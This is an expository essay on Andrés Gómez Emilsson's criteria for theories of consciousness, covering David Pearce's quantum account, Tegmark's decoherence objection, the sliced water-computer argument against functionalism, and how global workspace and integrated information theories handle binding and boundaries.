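# Andrés Gómez Emilsson's criteria for theories of consciousness

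## The four questions of the 2017 essay and the theory it defends

A theory of consciousness tries to explain how experience fits into the physical world, including why tasting a lemon feels like something and what about a brain makes this so. Philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed many such theories, but they disagree about what a successful one would have to explain. Andrés Gómez Emilsson, now research director of the Qualia Research Institute, addressed this question in *Raising the Table Stakes for Successful Theories of Consciousness*, an essay he published on his blog, Qualia Computing, in February 2017. He wrote that a scientific theory of consciousness must at least explain why consciousness exists, how one moment of experience can hold many pieces of information, how consciousness has effects, and why it has so many textures. These textures, which philosophers call qualia,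 are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the smell of coffee. He also required the theory to make predictions that an experiment could refute.

Gómez Emilsson credits the list to David Pearce in a footnote. Pearce wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), which argues for using biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world, and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Nick Bostrom in 1998, according to the podcast The Rational View. In *Schrödinger's Neurons*, Pearce asks the same four questions in nearly the same words and makes the same demand for risky predictions.

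Gómez Emilsson and Pearce went together to the Science of Consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona, in April 2016. In a Qualia Computing post about the trip, he described how Pearce had changed Gómez Emilsson's mind about functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, and computational functionalists hold that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. In high school, Gómez Emilsson thought the unity of experience followed more or less automatically from information processing. He later attributed this view to an "impoverished set of constraints" on what a theory had to explain, and the main constraint Pearce added was binding.

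The same post lists seven background assumptions that he and Pearce share, including that physics is causally closed, that the quantum wavefunction is real, and that putting two objects side by side does not create a third. The four questions don't include these assumptions, but Pearce's answers depend on all of them, so a reader can accept the questions and reject the answers.

### Why consciousness exists

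When you bite into a lemon, a physiologist can trace the acid to the receptors on your tongue, the signal along your nerves, and the wince that follows. Each step describes what some part of your body does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* says that even once we know all the functional, dynamical and structural facts, we can still ask why the mind is conscious. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies physical processes at all. Philosophers illustrate it with the "p-zombie", a creature physically identical to you that winces at the lemon but feels nothing.

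In *Non-Materialist Physicalism* (2014, updated 2016), Pearce starts from the point that the equations of physics describe how things relate to one another, such as how charge attracts charge, but not what those things are in themselves. He follows Bertrand Russell and Galen Strawson in supposing that experience is the stuff whose relations the equations describe. Panpsychism, as Pearce uses the word, is the weaker claim that matter has experiential properties in addition to its physical ones. Gómez Emilsson summarises Pearce's view by calling physics the science of "the flux of qualia".

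If that is right, nobody has to explain how unfeeling matter produces feeling, because there is no unfeeling matter. The remaining question is why anything exists. Here Gómez Emilsson points to Pearce's "zero ontology", the idea that reality as a whole contains no information, much as readers would learn nothing from a library holding every possible book. He says only that this may solve the problem. Pearce puts such questions beyond the scope of his paper, and in *David Pearce on the “Schrodinger’s Neurons Conjecture”* (2016) he called his own reliance on the idea a philosophical prejudice.

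So the theory replaces two mysteries with one, which is a real simplification. But taken alone, the claim about intrinsic natures has no observable consequences and, as Pearce grants, would seem to be speculative metaphysics. Any empirical support has to come from his answer to the next question.

### Unity and boundaries

When you watch a red ball roll across the floor, different groups of neurons register its colour, its shape and its motion. You see one ball, in one scene, along with the sound it makes. The binding problem is the question how many separate physical events, such as neurons firing, make up one unified experience. Pearce distinguishes "local" binding, which joins features into an object, from "global" binding, which joins objects into a single field for a single subject. Both can fail. People with simultanagnosia see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia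 cannot see motion. (A functionalist can welcome these cases, since they look a lot like faults in processing.)

Two people on a sofa watching the same ball have separate experiences, and neither experience includes the other. The boundary problem is the question of why a unified experience stops where it does, rather than including more or less. The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg raised it in a book defending a position he calls liberal naturalism. *Chapter 7 Paradoxes for Liberal Naturalism*, an online reading of that book, presents the problem as a difficulty for Rosenberg's own antiphysicalist framework. Gómez Emilsson poses it to everyone, including physicalists, and groups it with the binding problem under one number in his list. But a theorist might solve the binding problem without solving the boundary problem, by explaining why a brain's activity forms one thing but not why that thing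 ends at the skull.

Pearce argues for a quantum explanation of binding by ruling out a classical one. Neurons are separate cells, with gaps of 20 to 40 nanometres at their chemical synapses. If they are ordinary classical objects, he argues, firing at the same moment doesn't unite them, just as people who each hear one note don't together hear a symphony, so a single subject arising from them would be a miracle. Quantum mechanics, however, does contain wholes of the right sort. A system in a superposition is in a weighted combination of several configurations at once, and the shared state of entangled systems can't be fully described by listing the state of each. Pearce identifies a unified experience with one such state, spanning the neurons that handle colour, shape and motion.

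According to Gómez Emilsson, the world then consists of an enormous number of experiences, nearly all of them tiny and brief. A mountain is a heap of these tiny experiences. You, at this instant, are one large network of entanglement, and at a deeper level you are bigger than anything in the mountain. Each moment of your life is a different subject of experience. Electrical gradients across the brain create a kind of puzzle, and a great many slightly different networks compete to be its solution.

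The account of boundaries is weaker. Gómez Emilsson writes that the expansion of the universe causes "topological bifurcations" in the wavefunction, which leave some entangled networks unconnected to the rest of reality. This is hard to reconcile with Pearce's paper. A superposition loses its visible quantum behaviour through decoherence, which happens because the system becomes entangled with its surroundings. Entanglement therefore spreads outward and does not stop at the edge of a brain. Pearce holds that the branches of the wavefunction never completely separate, and that a looser coherence persists up to the scale of the whole universe. He denies that the universe is a mind, but if coherence only weakens gradually, he needs some threshold at which one mind ends, and he gives none.

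### Effects on behaviour

Causal efficacy is the power of consciousness to affect behaviour, including our talk about it. Epiphenomenalism denies that consciousness has any such power. When you touch a hot pan, snatch your hand away and say that it hurt, nerve signals and muscle contractions seem to account for the whole sequence, which leaves it unclear what the pain did. Gómez Emilsson describes the difficulty as a choice between causal impotence, where the pain does nothing, and causal overdetermination, where the hand moves for two reasons, each of them sufficient. Impotence is hard to accept because natural selection cannot favour a trait for effects it does not have. Pearce adds that an epiphenomenalist who reports on consciousness has already given it a causal role.

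Gómez Emilsson's answer to the hard problem also explains how consciousness can have causal effects. If experience is what physics describes, the pain and the nerve signal are not competing causes of your hand's movement. He puts it more starkly, saying that consciousness has causal power because it is the only thing that exists.

He then partly retracts this, writing that it seems at least a weak version of epiphenomenalism must be true because of the inverted spectrum. Someone who has always seen green where you see red and red where you see green, with every relation among the colours preserved, would stop at the same traffic lights as you. The particular look of red therefore appears to have no effect on behaviour, even if experience in general makes all the difference. This still leaves open whether the *painfulness* of pain makes someone pull their hand from a hot pan.

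### The variety of qualia

The palette problem is to explain why there are so many kinds of qualia and why they are related as they are. For example, orange looks like something between red and yellow, but nothing lies between the smell of coffee and the sound of a trumpet. The philosopher David Chalmers has raised a version of this problem against views like Pearce's. He argues that if experience is the inner nature of physical things, we should expect only a handful of basic qualities, because every electron is exactly like every other and has only a few properties.

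Pearce replies that modern physics describes the world in terms of fields, with particles as a derived notion, and that fields take a vast range of values and combine in superpositions. This allows for a variety of qualia without assigning a single quale to a single place. He admits that he lacks a "Rosetta Stone" for reading qualia off the equations, and he contrasts this with the case of light. Maxwell's equations contain no term for light, but they yield a speed of about 300,000 kilometres per second, which matched the known speed of light and made it inevitable that light would be identified as an electromagnetic wave, whereas nobody has derived a comparable number for the smell of coffee. Pearce also holds that one can grasp a quale only by experiencing it, which rules out a purely third-person check.

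Gómez Emilsson concedes most on this question. He allows that the proposed link between quantum fields and kinds of qualia seems far-fetched and faces "tremendous philosophical challenges". He calls the worst of these the being/form boundary, the problem of why a state should behave in a certain way *because of* how it feels. Positive and negative charges tend to cancel, and the "colour charges" of quarks combine into a neutral "white". As a compromise, he suggests that states of experience may likewise tend towards a full spectrum. Causal power would then belong to that general tendency, not to redness or sweetness as such.

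The suggestion is ingenious but has very little support. Quark colours are labels unrelated to anything people see, and no equation links the drift to any behaviour. The suggestion also meets only part of the third question's requirement, since specific qualia still have no causal effect. He finally defends it, again by elimination, arguing that qualia can't be anywhere else if a physicalist theory is to survive.

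### Risky prediction and the decoherence objection

The demand for testable predictions comes in two forms. The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that a good theory rules out results that could easily occur if it were false. The Bayesian form quantifies this. Suppose you give a theory a 1 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99. It predicts a result that has a probability of 90 per cent if the theory is true and 1 per cent if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. If the result occurs, you multiply the odds by 90 and get 90 to 99, or a probability of about 48 per cent. If it does not, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.99 and the theory's probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. For a prediction that almost every theory shares, such as that brain damage alters experience, the two probabilities might be 99 and 98 per cent, so a successful prediction would barely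 change the odds.

Pearce wants his theory to face a test of the first kind. He predicts superpositions of neurons that last less than a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and he proposes to look for them as follows. Grow a network of living neurons in a dish and train it to recognise various inputs. Use ordinary scanning to find which cells fire together for each input. Then apply matter-wave interferometry, a technique that reveals superpositions through the interference patterns they leave. Pearce lists three possible outcomes:

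- no interference, as theorists expect who think that superpositions collapse at large scales;
- interference that is random noise with respect to what the network is recognising;
- interference that involves exactly the neurons that fire together for that input.

Only the third would vindicate Pearce. If someone sees a chair, the superposition must involve the neurons that represent the chair, not the ones for a hippopotamus. That match is the riskiest part of his prediction. Any physicist who thinks the Schrödinger equation holds without exception already expects fleeting superpositions in neurons, so finding some would be only weak evidence for Pearce's theory over others.

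Nobody has run the experiment, and nobody could at present. The state of the art is roughly that of *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues, 2025), which reports quantum interference in clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms, with masses above 170,000 daltons, sent through three gratings of ultraviolet light. The clusters left a source cooled to 77 kelvin and flew through an ultra-high vacuum. Each was about 8 nanometres across, roughly the thickness of a neuron's membrane. The field's next goal, according to *Reflections on future problems in cluster science* (2026), is particles in the megadalton range. Neurons are far larger, have to stay warm and wet, and can't be sent through gratings. Pearce leaves the design of the crucial step to future experimenters, and in 2016 he was sometimes sceptical that anyone would ever do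 it.

A more serious objection concerns what such an experiment would find. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how long a neuron could remain in a superposition of firing and resting. About a million sodium ions cross a neuron's membrane when it fires, so in the superposition a million ions are both inside and outside the cell, in positions some 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with another ion or a water molecule fixes the position of one of these ions, and with a million of them exposed, the first collision comes almost at once. Tegmark estimated that collisions would end the superposition in 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and the electrical influence of nearby ions would end it in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Firing takes 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds, at least fifteen orders of magnitude longer. Even an imaginary neuron that moved only one ion would decohere in about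 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. He concluded that the brain is a classical system as far as thinking goes.

Tegmark's figures for neurons have held up well, even among people who argue for quantum effects in the brain. The best-known quantum theory of consciousness, Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's Orch OR, places these effects in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. Tegmark estimated that superpositions in microtubules last 10⁻¹³ seconds. Defenders of Orch OR argued for much longer times in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, but they agreed with his result for whole neurons, as *Quantum Models of Mind* notes. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review by physicists, agrees with Tegmark about both microtubules and neurons. Pearce's theory concerns superpositions of neurons, so the dispute over microtubules does not help defend it.

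Pearce accepts Tegmark's calculations but rejects his conclusion, treating as a prediction the result that Tegmark considered absurd. He compares the mind to a film running at somewhere between 10¹³ and more than 10²⁰ frames per second, and says we miss the gaps just as we do at 24. He uses selection to explain why the frames show chairs and lions instead of noise. The idea comes from the physicist Wojciech Zurek, whose "quantum Darwinism" explains the classical look of the world by the survival of the states that best withstand contact with their environment. Pearce supposes that superpositions in the brain compete in the same way, and that evolution has favoured nervous systems whose useful superpositions resist decoherence slightly better.

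This answers the complaint that such brief states are absurd, but that was never the strongest part of the case against the theory. Light needs about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds to cross a 20-nanometre synapse, hundreds to thousands of times longer than Tegmark's lifetimes for a neuron, so no signal could build a new superposition across two cells before the old one had gone. Selection would have to lengthen those lifetimes enormously, and Pearce offers neither a figure nor a molecular mechanism. He himself compares the proposal to Darwin's theory before Mendel. His third answer leaves everything from milliseconds upwards to conventional neuroscience, including the movement of a hand away from a hot pan. If conventional neuroscience explains that movement, it is unclear what the bound state contributed to it.

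Pearce does unusually well by the Popperian standard because he has named in advance a result that would refute his theory, which few people in this field do. The theory has not yet gained support by the Bayesian standard, because in Gómez Emilsson's wording the probabilities shift only once someone carries out the experiment. Pearce also asserts the high likelihood on his side of the ratio without deriving it. To derive it, he would have to show that selection makes matching superpositions common and noise rare.

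### What the essay leaves out

Gómez Emilsson says very little in the essay about rival theories. Most contemporary philosophies of mind, he writes, fail at least one of the four questions or predict nothing interesting, and he invites readers to change his mind. He does not go through the rivals or score them. The 2016 Qualia Computing post had named eight theories in rough order of their popularity at Tucson:

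1. integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with the cause-effect structure of a maximally integrated system;
2. Orch OR;
3. prediction error minimisation, on which the brain keeps correcting its own guesses about the world;
4. global neuronal workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its specialised systems;
5. panprotopsychism, on which the basic properties of matter are not experiences but can add up to them;
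6. a "nondual" monism that makes consciousness the one reality;
7. accounts that tie consciousness to action;
8. higher-order thought theory, on which a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about it.

Gómez Emilsson promised that the next article would weigh the strengths and weaknesses of the most prominent theories. The Qualia Computing index of posts, which runs to 2020, lists no such article. In *Qualia Formalism in the Water Supply* (2018), a Qualia Computing report on the 2018 conference, he again ranked the theories by popularity and said a full critique of integrated information theory was overdue. He gave his detailed verdicts on functionalism, global workspace theory and integrated information theory in other writings.

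The 2017 list omits valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and altered states of consciousness, though Gómez Emilsson made demands about both elsewhere. He mentions valence in the essay only in passing, when he wonders whether full-spectrum states might be the same thing as "hedonium", matter arranged to be as blissful as possible. He calls Pearce's four questions a bare minimum and refers readers to his colleague Michael Johnson's eight problems for a more comprehensive set. In *Principia qualia*, Johnson (2017) asks which tasks are necessary and sufficient for solving consciousness, and proposes an answer to why some things feel better than others.

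## How functionalism and global workspace theory fare

Gómez Emilsson made his most detailed case against functionalism after the 2017 essay on Qualia Computing, in two papers with Chris Percy of the University of Derby, published in 2022 and 2023. Nearly all of that case concerns his second question, about unity and boundaries.

Functionalists do better on some other questions. If pain is whatever state is caused by injury and makes you snatch your hand from a hot pan, then pain has effects, and natural selection could favour it. Functionalists can also explain why orange falls between red and yellow by pointing to how the visual system compares colours. They have more trouble with the inverted spectrum, since the two people in that case are in the same functional state. They answer the question of why consciousness exists at all by saying that nothing remains to explain once the functions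 are in place, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks a p-zombie is possible.

Functionalism nonetheless came first among accounts of consciousness in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, as Percy (2024) notes in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* One of the best-known arguments for it is David Chalmers's "fading qualia". Suppose a surgeon replaces your neurons one by one with chips that respond to every input just as the neurons did. You still say that you are conscious. If the finished silicon brain feels nothing, then either your experience vanished with a single swap, which seems bizarre, or it faded while you insisted that nothing had changed. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* gives the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's reply that a sceptic who distrusts what a silicon brain reports has no reason to trust a half-silicon one.

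### A computer made of water

Computational functionalists hold that any machine will do if it runs the right program. So Gómez Emilsson and Percy, in their 2022 paper, describe one that runs on water. A stream stands for 1 and a dry pipe for 0. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, consists of two jets aimed at each other. When both run, they collide and the water drops into a cup that feeds the output pipe. When only one runs, it shoots past the cup into a drain. Swap the drain and the output pipe and you have an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Now feed the AND gate's output into an XOR gate, along with a stream that never stops:

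NAND(a, b) = XOR(1, AND(a, b))

An XOR gate that takes the AND gate's output and a constant 1 acts as a NAND gate. It gives 0 when a and b are both 1, and gives 1 in every other case. Engineers can build any logical circuit from NAND gates alone. With enough memory and a clock, such as a cup that fills and empties itself at regular intervals, the water computer can run any program a laptop can, though it would be enormous and would often break down. If running the right program is enough for consciousness, this machine can be conscious.

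The gates work in two dimensions, and their depth from front to back only makes the streams thicker. Gómez Emilsson and Percy therefore cut a slit through every pipe and gate and fit a thin, rigid sheet that slides in along the direction of flow. Pressing a button inserts the sheet, which divides each stream lengthwise into a front and a back stream. The streams still collide, drop and drain as before, so there are now two computers running the same program, and food colouring poured into one never reaches the other. Pressing the button again lifts the sheet out and merges the two computers. The amount of water stays the same throughout.

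### One experience or a thousand

Suppose the program produces an hour of severe pain. Some functionalists count experiences by counting running copies, which Gómez Emilsson and Percy call the token interpretation. They have to accept that the sheet turned one sufferer into two. Slice each half again and there are four, and after n rounds there are 2ⁿ. If the pipes start out a metre deep, ten rounds give 1,024 computers in layers about a millimetre thick. Twenty would give 1,048,576 in layers of about a micrometre, although friction and surface tension would stop the water long before that. Anyone who counts moral patients one by one must treat the first ten rounds as adding 1,023 hours of agony. Lifting the sheets then removes 1,023 subjects, and it isn't obvious whether that is a mercy or a massacre. (Gómez Emilsson and Percy compare it with general anaesthesia, which also switches experience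 off reversibly and which many people do not regard as a harm in itself.)

Other functionalists count kinds of computation, so that two identical copies share one experience however far apart they are. This type interpretation has problems once the copies differ. If any difference makes a new experience, then flipping a different bit in each of the 1,024 layers creates over a thousand subjects almost as easily as the sheets did. If it takes a threshold of, say, 1,000 differing bits, the thousandth flip doubles the number of subjects, and nobody has a reason to prefer 1,000 to 999. If the second experience arrives gradually, the machine at some point contains 1.3 subjects, and there is no way to say which half contributes the 0.3, because each differs from the other by the same amount.

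The type interpretation also has an unpleasant consequence for ethics. Say Alice and Bob each suffer at 8 out of 10 and Carol at 3, so their suffering totals 19. If you could nudge all three brains into exactly the same computation at level 8, only one experience would remain and the total would fall to 8. Judged by the total, this would be an improvement, even though Carol would suffer more.

A functionalist can accept the multiplication. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, credit the basic puzzle to Nick Bostrom, who imagined splitting an ordinary computer in two, for instance by putting insulation inside its copper wires. Bostrom accepted that the copies are separate experiences, and even that there can be a fraction of a subject. Gómez Emilsson and Percy allow this reply. They also allow a functionalist to stop tying moral value to the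 number of subjects, or to adopt open individualism, the view that the universe contains only one subject. A theorist could instead require something besides computation, such as a particular physical substrate, but that gives up the view under attack. Gómez Emilsson and Percy add that intuitions have a poor record in science, citing geocentrism.

Multiplying experiences without adding matter has a physical parallel, since sawing a bar magnet in half gives two magnets with no extra iron. But each magnet is weaker than the original, whereas each half of the water computer runs the whole program, so a functionalist can't say that either experience has shrunk. Gómez Emilsson and Percy rely on the intuition that the amount of experience should keep pace with the amount of physical stuff, which functionalists don't have to share. This reply is harder for people who became functionalists because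 of the fading qualia argument. That argument depends on finding it bizarre that one small swap could make a whole experience disappear, and here pushing a button does so, even if the sheet passes through every gate at once.

Campero and colleagues also wonder whether the insulation is needed. The front half of each stream carried the right pattern before the sheet went in, so perhaps both computations were already there and pressing the button creates no new mind. But then every layer of water that someone could mark off counts equally, and the functionalist can't say how many minds the uncut machine contained.

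### Where binding would stop

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, make a related argument against any theory that explains binding by causal or informational links. If two events belong to one experience because one affects the other, then the neurons for a ball's colour and shape qualify. But your neurons also affect a friend's through the air and an eardrum when you talk, so they qualify too. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy write that this solution to the binding problem "over-delivers", because everything ends up bound together.

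Requiring strong links doesn't solve the problem, because nothing in the idea of a causal link determines where to set the cut-off. Suppose links within your visual system have a strength of 100, links between your vision and your hearing 10, and links between you and your friend 1. A cut-off of 5 gives one experience per person, but 50 would split your sight from your hearing, and 0.5 would fuse you with your friend. Picking 5 requires already knowing the answer. Looking for the most tightly connected region doesn't help either, because the visual system alone is more tightly connected than the whole brain.

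Global workspace theory seems better placed because it distinguishes what you experience from what you don't. Coalitions of neurons compete, and the winner's content enters a central network that broadcasts it across the brain, while the losers' content stays unconscious. But theorists must also specify where the workspace itself ends. If they define it as the human brain's, they are stipulating the boundary, and they must then either deny that an octopus is conscious or admit that the theory has no implications for octopuses. If they define it abstractly, as any system in which one part's message reaches many specialised parts, the first difficulty returns, because a company with an all-staff mailing list might qualify, and so might many overlapping circuits inside one head.

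A workspace theorist could accept the narrow definition. Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, argues that the field is wrong to assume it should seek a general theory. But accepting the narrow definition means giving up any verdict on whether animals or machines are conscious, which is much of what people want from a theory. The abstract definition could also work if someone found a principled condition that excludes the mailing list, and the 2023 paper doesn't show that this is impossible.

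Percy is more cautious than the joint papers might suggest. In a 2024 draft written alone, Percy imagines a laptop that displays a maths question and a robot that reads the screen and speaks the answer to a blind user. The physics contains one web of causes, so whether the algorithm runs on the laptop alone or on the laptop and robot together depends on the user's interests. This puts computational theories, including global workspace theory, under pressure to give up at least one of three attractive claims: that consciousness has effects, that it can arise in any material, and that few things are conscious. Percy finds no existing algorithm that avoids this problem, but thinks some complex ones might.

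### What follows for digital computers

Gómez Emilsson draws a stronger conclusion in *Digital Sentience*, arguing that getting complex, unified experience out of a digital computer is somewhere between difficult and impossible. Transistors and pulses of current have no sharp physical boundaries. What a chip computes also depends on how someone interprets it. Campero and colleagues give the example of a gate that is an AND gate if 5 volts means 1 and an OR gate if 5 volts means 0. Engineers also design chips so that the state of the whole machine never disturbs the individual operations, which leaves a unified experience with no causal role.

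The "costs of embodiment" argument is more modest. Computer scientists usually measure a task by counting steps, which can hide what those steps require in physical space. Wiring together every pair of six points on a circle takes 15 wires, which cross 15 times. With a hundred points, it takes 4,950 wires, which cross 3,921,225 times, and signals can interfere with one another at each crossing. This is a fair reason to expect a brain simulation to need more resources than a step count suggests, but it isn't evidence that the simulation would feel nothing.

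Campero and colleagues sort fourteen challenges to digital consciousness by level, from input and output down to physical implementation, and by force, from degree 1 (a challenge to functionalism that leaves conscious computers possible) to degree 3 (conscious computers are impossible). They place both slicing and the topology of electromagnetic fields, the basis of Gómez Emilsson's own proposal, at the level of physical implementation and at degree 3, which six of the fourteen reach. The degree measures how much would follow if an objection succeeded, not whether it succeeds, and the four authors disagree about the latter. They call the result of slicing counterintuitive only "for some".

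Degree 3 also seems to overstate what slicing shows on its own. A functionalist who accepts the multiplication is still left with many conscious computers. Ruling them out requires the further premise that experiences cannot multiply in this way.

### Rejecting the demand

Some defenders reject the questions. Illusionists hold that we are wrong about the nature of our own consciousness, and that a theory should explain why people believe they have qualia. In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) describe a detailed version, Michael Graziano's attention schema theory. It holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of where its limbs are. The model represents attention as something ethereal, which we come to call consciousness. An illusionist can treat the single, sharply bounded subject as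 another feature of this model. There would then be no deep fact about how many experiences the sliced computer has, and Gómez Emilsson and Percy concede that eliminating the discrete first-person perspective makes their puzzle moot.

A less drastic reply is to challenge the concept of consciousness in Gómez Emilsson's first question. Rosenthal and Weisberg, in *Concepts and Definitions of Consciousness*, separate "inscrutable" concepts of consciousness, which block any informative explanation in other terms, from "scrutable" ones, which permit it. A functionalist can object that the question's concept is inscrutable, so no functional account could ever pass. He would presumably answer that a theory must still explain the smell of coffee, however awkward the concept, and neither side can settle the disagreement by citing an experiment.

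The unity of consciousness faces a more empirical challenge. Moutoussis and Zeki argued in 1997 that the brain may hold many consciousnesses at once, because people perceive colour and motion at slightly different times. Doerig and colleagues point out that most researchers still take consciousness to be unified. Gómez Emilsson is not alone in asking theories to explain this unity. In *Studying the whole of consciousness*, Klein and Barron (2025) treat how the whole relates to its parts as central to the mystery.

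Functionalists can also accept vague boundaries. In the comments on SelfAwarePatterns' *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?*, a functionalist blogger points out that life has fuzzy edges too, with viruses as the usual example, and is open to the idea that billions of monks passing messages could make up a conscious mind. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, discusses creatures that are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. But both discussions are about whether a system is conscious at all. To answer the boundary problem, a functionalist needs it to be vague where a single experience ends.

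Gómez Emilsson argues in *Digital Sentience* that blurred edges to an experience make no sense, because they would break a rule: if sensation A occurs in the same experience as B, and B in the same experience as C, then A and C must share an experience as well. But blurred edges can satisfy a version of the rule in which sharing comes in degrees, and A and C must share an experience at least as much as the weaker of the two links, A to B and B to C. If A and B are together to degree 1, and B and C to degree 0.3, then A and C can be together to degree 0.3 without contradiction. This version does exclude slow fading. In a chain of sensations each joined to the next at 0.9, the two ends must also be joined at 0.9 or more. His argument therefore works against experiences that trail off by small steps, but it doesn't rule out every blurred edge. In 2022 he and Percy had allowed that awareness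 might fade out like the edge of a cloud.

### How the list affects the score

Doerig and colleagues set the hard problem aside and judge theories by how they handle data. They propose four tests:

- A theory should explain cases that have both a conscious and an unconscious version.
- It should survive the "unfolding argument", which targets theories that make consciousness depend on a particular wiring when other wirings produce identical behaviour.
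- It should not make tiny networks conscious, or fill one brain with conscious subsystems, without a principled defence.
- It should have definite implications for systems other than awake humans.

Global workspace theory passes three criteria. It deals well with masking, for example, in which a second image hides an arrow that still affects how fast people respond. Workspace theorists explain that the second image keeps the arrow out of the workspace. Broadcasting doesn't depend on one kind of wiring, and any system with a workspace, animal or machine, counts as conscious. The theory fails on small networks, because two outlying neurons connected to a very small workspace meet the definition. The brain also contains billions of subsystems that meet it, which is close to the boundary problem. SelfAwarePatterns objects that workspace theory was only meant to supplement models of the brain,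 and that judging it alone is unfair. That defence moves the theory back towards the narrow definition, and so towards not determining whether other systems are conscious.

The two lists differ on what counts as evidence. Doerig and colleagues discount binding, because the brain also binds features into objects that people never consciously see. They also discount altered states, because someone on LSD is conscious throughout, which leaves no unconscious case for comparison. By these standards global workspace theory does well, while Pearce's theory, which rests on binding, would struggle with the first test. On Gómez Emilsson's questions, a workspace theorist can explain effects on behaviour and make testable predictions, but can say little about why broadcasting feels like anything or why red looks as it does.

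In a separate manuscript, Percy identifies five published lists of this kind, with 19 distinct requirements between them. The longest has 11 items, so a theory could satisfy all of them and still fail the other eight.

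## How integrated information theory fares

Integrated information theory (IIT) has an explicit rule for where one experience ends and another begins, which global workspace theory lacks. Gómez Emilsson has come closest to a full critique of IIT in a 2025 paper with Percy, where they are much more sympathetic to it than they are to functionalism in their other work.

### How the theory picks out a subject

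In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) start from experience and list what is true of every conceivable experience, whereas most neuroscientists start from the brain and look for whatever accompanies consciousness. Suppose you wake up and see a white wall, your bed and your body. That experience exists for you, it is this particular one, and it has parts that stand in relations, such as the body lying on the bed. It is also a single whole, since you don't see the left side separately from the right, and it is definite, since it includes the scene in front of you but not the wall behind your head. Wholeness and definiteness are roughly the subjects of the binding and boundary problems, so IIT theorists have to deal with both from the outset.

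They then turn each feature into a requirement on physical systems, which they describe as sets of units with a table of probabilities for what the units will do next. They measure wholeness with phi. To calculate it, you divide the system where the cut does least damage and measure how much of its power over its own past and future states it loses. For example, the 2026 paper *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* compares noisy networks made of rings, in which each unit drives the next. A single ring has a phi of about 0.49. A network of several separate rings has a phi of 0, because you can divide it between the rings without cutting any connections.

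Definiteness becomes the exclusion rule. Among candidate systems that share a unit, only the one with the highest phi exists as a subject. IIT theorists call this system a complex and identify its experience with its cause-effect structure, the full pattern of what its units do to one another, singly and in combination.

In *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025) adapt a network of six units, A, B, C, D, i and o, from IIT's training materials. It contains 63 possible sets of units. If, to use invented numbers, A and B together had a phi of 0.2, A to D had 0.5, and all six had 0.1, then A to D would form the main complex. Neither A and B nor all six units would form another subject. The remaining units, i and o, would each be a tiny complex with some minimal experience.

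The same comparison keeps you separate from a friend you are talking to, provided the two brains together have a lower phi than either has alone. If someone kept adding wires between your brains, you would remain two people until one extra wire raised the joint phi above that of either brain, and then a single person would replace you both. This is strange, but it avoids the arbitrary cut-off that Gómez Emilsson and Percy found in other causal theories, because IIT theorists compare candidates with one another rather than with a fixed threshold.

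The rule of choosing the system with the highest phi doesn't guarantee that this system is the right size. The visual system might have higher phi than the larger region that supports your whole experience. But phi depends on more than the density of connections. Adding units can give a system more cause-effect power while spreading that power over more possible states, so phi can peak at an intermediate size, though whether it does in a brain has to be calculated.

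### When the subject moves

Percy and Gómez Emilsson find IIT's answer distinctive because it relies on a claim about existence, that "what exists is what exists the most", rather than on a kind of information processing. A brain could combine information about colour and shape well enough to catch a ball without putting them in one experience. According to IIT, the units in a complex cease to exist as separate things, so the complex is a real whole with a real boundary. This conflicts with common sense, but so do the alternatives, since someone who thinks only fundamental particles exist has to deny that cats exist. Percy and Gómez Emilsson accept that IIT's answer might work for a brain frozen at one instant.

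Phi depends on which neurons are firing as well as on how they connect, so the main complex can move while the wiring stays fixed. If it grows from units J, K, P and Q to include L, perhaps your awareness expands. If it shifts to adjacent units, you can picture a fire spreading to new ground as it burns out behind. But it might also reappear at least two connections away from every unit in the old complex.

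If you stay where you were when the highest phi moves to another complex in your brain, a new and more integrated subject has appeared elsewhere in your head. This is consistent with IIT, but experimenters can no longer assume that the highest phi in the brain belongs to the person answering their questions. If you move to the new complex, you have crossed part of your brain without passing through the space between. That would require a non-physical self, a quantum effect large enough to matter for a mind, or a series of small local steps too fast to appear at the complex's own timescale. The small steps are the most conservative option, but IIT theorists would have to work out the mathematics.

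Percy and Gómez Emilsson also consider three ways of avoiding the choice:

- **No self lasts from one moment to the next.** Nothing then has to move, but theorists must explain why experience seems continuous. Experimenters still lose the shortcut, though they could look for complexes connected to immediate memory.
- **Complexes are not the basic things that exist.** They might be useful descriptions, or patterns of units, or several of them might belong to one self. The lower-level units would then do all the causal work, leaving human consciousness with none.
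- **Experience needs no binding.** A single unit might hold all of it, but theorists would have to explain why experience seems so rich and why neuroscientists find its contents spread across the brain.

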